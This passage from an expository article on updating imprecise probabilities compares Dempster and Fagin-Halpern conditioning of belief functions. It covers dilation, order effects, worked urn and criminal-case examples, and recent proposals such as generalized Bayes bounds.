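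However, a lower probability can still fall whatever we learn. After either answer from the jailer, a's probability goes from exactly 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2. Statisticians call this *dilation*. It causes no sure loss, but someone who values a bet by its lowest expected payoff would pay not to hear the jailer's answer.

The rule also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose the frame is {a, b, c, d}, with a mass of 1/4 on each of {a}, {b}, {c} and {c,d}. We learn that the truth is neither c nor d. Since a and b have equal probabilities under every compatible distribution, each should now have 1/2. The formulas agree if we learn both facts together, but not if we learn them one at a time:

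| What we learn | Interval for a |
|---|---|
| Not c and not d, together | 0.5 |
| First not d, then not c | 0.429 to 0.571 |
| First not c, then not d | 0.4 to 0.6 |

After we learn "not d", the probabilities of a and b each lie between 1/4 and 1/3. They are still equal in every distribution, but the new belief function keeps only their separate bounds, so the second step allows a to be 1/4 while b is 1/3. Dempster conditioning gives 0.5 whatever the order of conditioning.

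Keeping the full set of distributions instead of a belief function avoids the problem but requires more computation. Shafer was not sure that order-independence was worth keeping, since a protocol already fixes the order in which we can learn things.

Belief functions cannot represent some kinds of partial knowledge, even before any updating. Pearl considers the case where the conditional probabilities are known but the prior is not, as is usual for a statistician. Suppose e has probability 0.8 under H and 0.4 under not-H, and the prior of H could be anything. Each of the four combinations of H or not-H with e or not-e could have probability 0, so none can receive mass individually. But the probability of e is at least 0.4 and that of not-e at least 0.2. The probability that H and e are both true or both false is at least 0.6, and the probability that exactly one is true is at least 0.2.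 Each of these events contains two combinations, so a belief function with these bounds would have to give the four pairs masses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4 instead of the required 1.

### Later proposals

Later authors have disagreed about which conditioning rule to keep. Kerkvliet and Meester keep Dempster's formula for conditioning but reject his rule for combining evidence, which they say confuses independent evidence with independent phenomena. They derive the conditioning formula by treating each mass as the ordinary probability of having a particular piece of knowledge, then conditioning on that knowledge being consistent with what we learn. They also give a betting interpretation and a law of large numbers for belief functions.

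In one of Kerkvliet and Meester's examples, the evidence in a criminal case puts 0.9 on {father, mother} and 0.1 on {son}. If the culprit must be a man, Dempster conditioning gives the father 0.9, while the Fagin-Halpern interval runs from 0 to 0.9. They find 0.9 more appropriate.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *Total Belief Theorem and Generalized Bayes' Theorem*, reach the opposite conclusion from an example with the same structure. One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and says it is not black. Dempster conditioning gives yellow exactly 2/3, but if the urn contains no yellow balls, the correct probability is 0. The Fagin-Halpern interval, from 0 to 2/3, is right. The paper derives the Fagin-Halpern formulas from a version of the law of total probability for belief functions.

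Both intuitions are reasonable because the numbers mean different things. The urn's two thirds is a proportion of the balls, and all of those balls might be black. The 0.9 in the criminal case measures evidence that applies in full to either parent, so ruling out the mother does not weaken it against the father. If the 0.9 were the probability that one of the parents did it, ruling out the mother could leave the father with any probability from 0 to 0.9, and the Fagin-Halpern interval would be correct there too.

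In decision theory, *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for updating every prior, as a counterpart to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for the Dempster-Shafer rule. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposed a more general rule that includes both rules as special cases. Hill's rule keeps the conditional beliefs a person holds with more confidence and gives up those they hold with less.

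Bayes' rule can be applied to a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors. If the doctor's test favours the disease by some ratio between 2 and 8, the lowest posterior is 6/13, or about 0.46, which comes from the lowest prior and the lowest ratio. Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane gave an upper bound on the posterior in 1990 for a set of priors and one exact likelihood. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023) extended it to sets of priors and likelihoods in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, and gave a sufficient condition for the bound to be exact.

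Dilation remains a problem for this approach. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) links it to the failure of two standard postulates of belief revision, the logical theory of how to change one's beliefs. These postulates can fail even when the new information is consistent with the old. The paper leaves open whether to give up the postulates or to conclude that conditioning is not a reasonable way to revise imprecise beliefs.

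Dempster conditioning is also still in use. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) presents it as the conditioning that follows naturally from Dempster's rule. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) derives another option, applying the multiply-and-rescale method of possibility theory, described earlier, to a prior and likelihoods. The doctor's prior has possibility values of 1 for H and 0.7 for not-H. Evidence favouring H by 4 to 1 gives an interval of 0.825 to 1, the same as Dempster's rule. Evidence against H by 4 to 1 gives 0 to 0.357, even though Bayes' rule gives H a probability of at least 0.097 for any prior of 0.3 or more.
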